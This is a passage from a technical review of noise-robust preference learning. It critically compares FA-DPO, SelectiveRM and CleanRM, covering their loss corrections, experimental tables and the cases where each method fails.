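When flips are common, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence. A label with ρ = 50% has no influence, and one with a higher ρ pushes the model toward the opposite preference. Xu and colleagues say that the zero weight filters out ambiguous, low-margin pairs. In their model, however, a near-tie means that p is about 50%, and careful annotators can split evenly on such a pair without making any errors.

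The correction also doesn't stop memorisation. When each pair has one label and ρ is below one half, the loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of that label grows, towards a limit of 0.36 for ρ = 30%. Xu and colleagues limit memorisation by training for a single pass over the data.

They prove that training with the corrected loss gives the same model as training on clean data if ρ is correct, and that the regression converges quickly if the preference probabilities are correct. But the method has to estimate both, using the regression for ρ and the model trained with the corrected loss for the preference probabilities. The second proof also requires preference probabilities to stay a fixed distance from one half, which excludes pairs at the decision boundary.

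The regression could in principle represent margin-dependent noise, because the absolute margin is one of its features. But a logistic error probability, σ(−1 − 0.22·|true margin|), reproduces every label share in the table of halved rewards to within one percentage point. Real data would rarely be precise enough to distinguish this noise from smaller rewards with no slips.

### Reversing every label in a region

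For their main tests, Xu and colleagues created noise with a random logistic function of the same kinds of features. They adjusted the function so that a chosen share of pairs scored at least 0.8, and reversed the labels of those pairs. Each pair's flip probability was therefore either 0 or 1. To imitate imperfect knowledge of what caused the noise, they gave FA-DPO's regression only the length features.

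The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs. The best competitor is the most accurate of four other methods, three of which are designed for noisy preferences.

| Model and dataset | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Best competitor | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
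| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

FA-DPO was no less accurate at 40% noise than at 20%. This was possible only because the noise was so regular that, once the regression has learned which pairs have reversed labels, the loss can flip them all back and recover the clean data. If random errors had flipped 40% of the labels instead, labels on close pairs would carry only about 4% of their original information, and no estimate of ρ could restore the rest.

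The tests also contained few near-ties. Before adding noise to UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues removed every pair whose ratings differed by 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. HH_Golden has such a wide gap between preferred and rejected responses that ordinary DPO reaches 98.9% on clean labels.

The condition with no added flips is closer to real annotation, because it kept the near-ties in the training set and used all six features. FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the best competitor on about 1,400 test pairs, which excluded near-ties. Its answers beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time (counting ties as half a win), about the same as ordinary DPO's 67.0%. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the pairs with a high estimated ρ had wrong labels.

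FA-DPO trains a policy directly, but its loss also works unchanged for a separate reward model, with p = σ(r_w − r_l), and the first proof covers this case. The length and predicted-margin features are still available, but the log-probability features would need a language model alongside the reward model, which outputs only a score. The experiments measured the policy's implicit reward, so they don't show how much a separate reward model would gain.

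A single flip probability per pair can't represent a bias towards one of the responses, since all six features stay the same when the responses swap places. In the earlier example of length bias, 40% of careful annotators preferred the longer response but 60% of the labels favoured it. With any ρ below one half, a model trained with FA-DPO's loss would still rank the longer response higher.

### SelectiveRM leaves out labels that don't fit

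SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues used to set aside suspect labels, doesn't estimate a probability for each label. It estimates one noise rate for the dataset and relies on smoothness to find the labels that exceed it. It scores single responses labelled "good" or "bad", and training repeats these steps:

1. A frozen language model turns every response into an embedding z, and a small network predicts whether the response is good.
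2. For each label i and each prediction j, the method calculates a matching cost, ‖z_i − z_j‖² + loss(label i, prediction j).
3. A partial optimal transport solver matches labels with predictions as cheaply as possible. It has to match only a share κ of them, where κ is one minus the estimated noise rate.
4. The network trains on the matched labels.

Suppose two almost identical responses each have a predicted 90% chance of being good, but one is labeled "bad". Matching that label with either prediction gives a loss of at least 2.3, while matching a "good" label gives a loss of 0.1, so the solver leaves out the "bad" label. The distance term prevents the solver from matching that label at a low loss with the prediction for an unrelated bad response.

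Pan and colleagues present the method as a remedy for input-dependent noise, but in their main experiment they flipped 20% of the labels in each class, with the same flip probability for every response. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test labels.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best competitor | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
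| Partial matching without the distance term | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain came from leaving out high-cost labels. Comparing neighbours added only 0.002 on two datasets and 0.005 on the third. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM also had 24% to 30% less error than ordinary training with each of six other language models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

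A lower squared error may not mean a better ranking. With 20% uniform noise, a network that learns the noisy labels perfectly predicts 80% for a response that is certainly good and 20% for one that is certainly bad. This shrinkage toward 50% can add up to 0.04 to the squared error without changing the order of any two responses. All three improvements over ordinary training are smaller than that. Forward correction, which should undo the shrinkage, lowered the HelpSteer error only to 0.080, but it relied on estimated flip rates. Reporting how often each model ranks two responses correctly would show how much of the gain reflects better ranking.

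### When the neighbours have wrong labels too

SelectiveRM relies on correct labels agreeing with their neighbours better than wrong ones do. Suppose 60 of 100 similar good responses are labelled "bad" because annotators share a dislike of short answers. A network that has learned the local average predicts a 60% chance of "bad". The loss is then 0.51 for a wrong label and 0.92 for a correct one, so the correct labels are harder to match. If the method leaves out 20 labels from this group, all 20 are correct, and the share of wrong labels rises from 60% to 75%. The next round of training raises the loss on the remaining correct labels further.

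Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the premise may fail if an adversary makes the noise look systematic. A shared preference for long answers has the same effect, even without an adversary.

Under the logistic noise model, fewer than half of the labels are wrong at any true margin, so a large enough neighbourhood has a correct majority, but a small one often doesn't. Where 40% of the labels are wrong, the majority of five independent neighbours is wrong 32% of the time, and with 51 neighbours this falls to about 7%. Where 5% are wrong, the majority of five is wrong about once in 900 cases. The transport step also uses only one batch at a time, and batches of 512 examples worked best. A response with 50 close neighbours among HelpSteer's 28,000 examples would have about one of them in its batch, though the network's predictions also depend on the others.

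Berthon and colleagues showed a related failure with points in three concentric rings. They corrupted 40% of the labels on average, with far more errors near the top of the plot than near the bottom, and trained a network on the examples with the smallest loss. After ten passes, the selected points came mainly from the clean region, so the network trained little on the rest. They expect automatic relabelling to fail in the same places, because the classifier is weakest where the noise is heaviest.

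Smoothness can also make a correct label look wrong. The medicine answer with the dangerous dose deserves its "bad" label, but the label would look like an error because many similar answers are safe.

The quota κ is also hard to set. Pan and colleagues found that SelectiveRM works best when κ is close to the true share of correct labels, which they estimate with Cleanlab. In the earlier example with logistic noise, confident learning estimated the noise rate at 4.7% at most, when it was actually 15%. With that estimate, SelectiveRM would keep more than two thirds of the errors even if every label it left out were wrong.

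### CleanRM calibrates on a few clean labels

Noisy labels alone generally can't identify flip probabilities that vary between examples, so *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. Like SelectiveRM, the method scores single responses as good or bad.

A small network estimates two flip probabilities for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets the label "bad", and ν, the chance of the opposite error. With "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0, the method converts each noisy label into an estimate of the true one:

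(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" one becomes −0.5. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but their average is right. If 80% of a group of responses are truly good, 78% get the label "good", and the converted labels average 0.8.

CleanRM then uses optimal transport to compare the converted labels with the clean ones, again using both the labels and the distance between embeddings. It adjusts μ and ν until the two sets agree as closely as possible. The proof that this recovers the true rates requires clean examples of both classes near every response, which is hard to meet when the clean set is 5% of a dataset like HelpSteer, or about 1,400 labels.

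The reward model then trains on a corrected loss, which for a "good" label is

((1 − ν)·loss("good") − μ·loss("bad")) / (1 − μ − ν)

The average of this loss over the possible mistakes equals the loss on the true label. If both flip probabilities are 30%, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75, and at 45% they are 5.5 and −4.5. A single label therefore has the most influence where labels are least reliable, and the errors cancel only when averaged over many similar examples. Because of the negative term, the loss on a memorised label also falls without limit, whereas FA-DPO's loss levels off. Pan and colleagues stop training CleanRM early, using validation labels with the same kind of noise.

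The noise in this study varied between examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the clean data, then set each response's flip probability by scaling that model's prediction. The table compares mean squared errors on clean test labels.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| Best competitor with clean labels (TrainRef) | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.057 |
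| CleanRM, one flip rate for all responses | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| CleanRM, FA-DPO's type of correction | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.066 |
| CleanRM | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response clearly helped. SelectiveRM also did well without any clean labels, which is better evidence for it than its own uniform-noise experiment. However, several competitors had lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset. That measure favors predictions close to 0 or 1, so squared error is the fairer test of probabilities.

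The comparison lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. The network on top of the language model is small, and the language model had already been trained as a reward model, so the 1,400 clean labels alone might train it fairly well. The simulated flip probabilities also came from a reward model's predictions, which probably makes them easier for a similar network to learn than the mistakes of real annotators.

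In reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B, CleanRM raised the HarmBench safety score from 0.665 with ordinary training to 0.794, compared with 0.727 for SelectiveRM.

Neither SelectiveRM nor CleanRM has been tested on flipped comparisons. Both label single responses "good" or "bad" by splitting a rating scale at a threshold, so the hard cases are responses near the threshold. Two responses that both deserve 1 out of 4 are nearly tied when compared, but each is clearly bad. Two almost equally good responses get different labels if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

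Pan and colleagues list extending CleanRM to comparisons as future work. Its two flip probabilities would help there because they can represent a bias towards one response. In the length example, slips reverse 10% of the choices for the longer response and 40% of those for the shorter one, and 60% of the resulting labels favour the longer response. CleanRM's conversion gives (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.4), or 40%, which is the share of careful annotators who prefer the longer response. The clean labels would have to include enough pairs in which the shorter response is better, and the people who check them could not share the annotators' bias.
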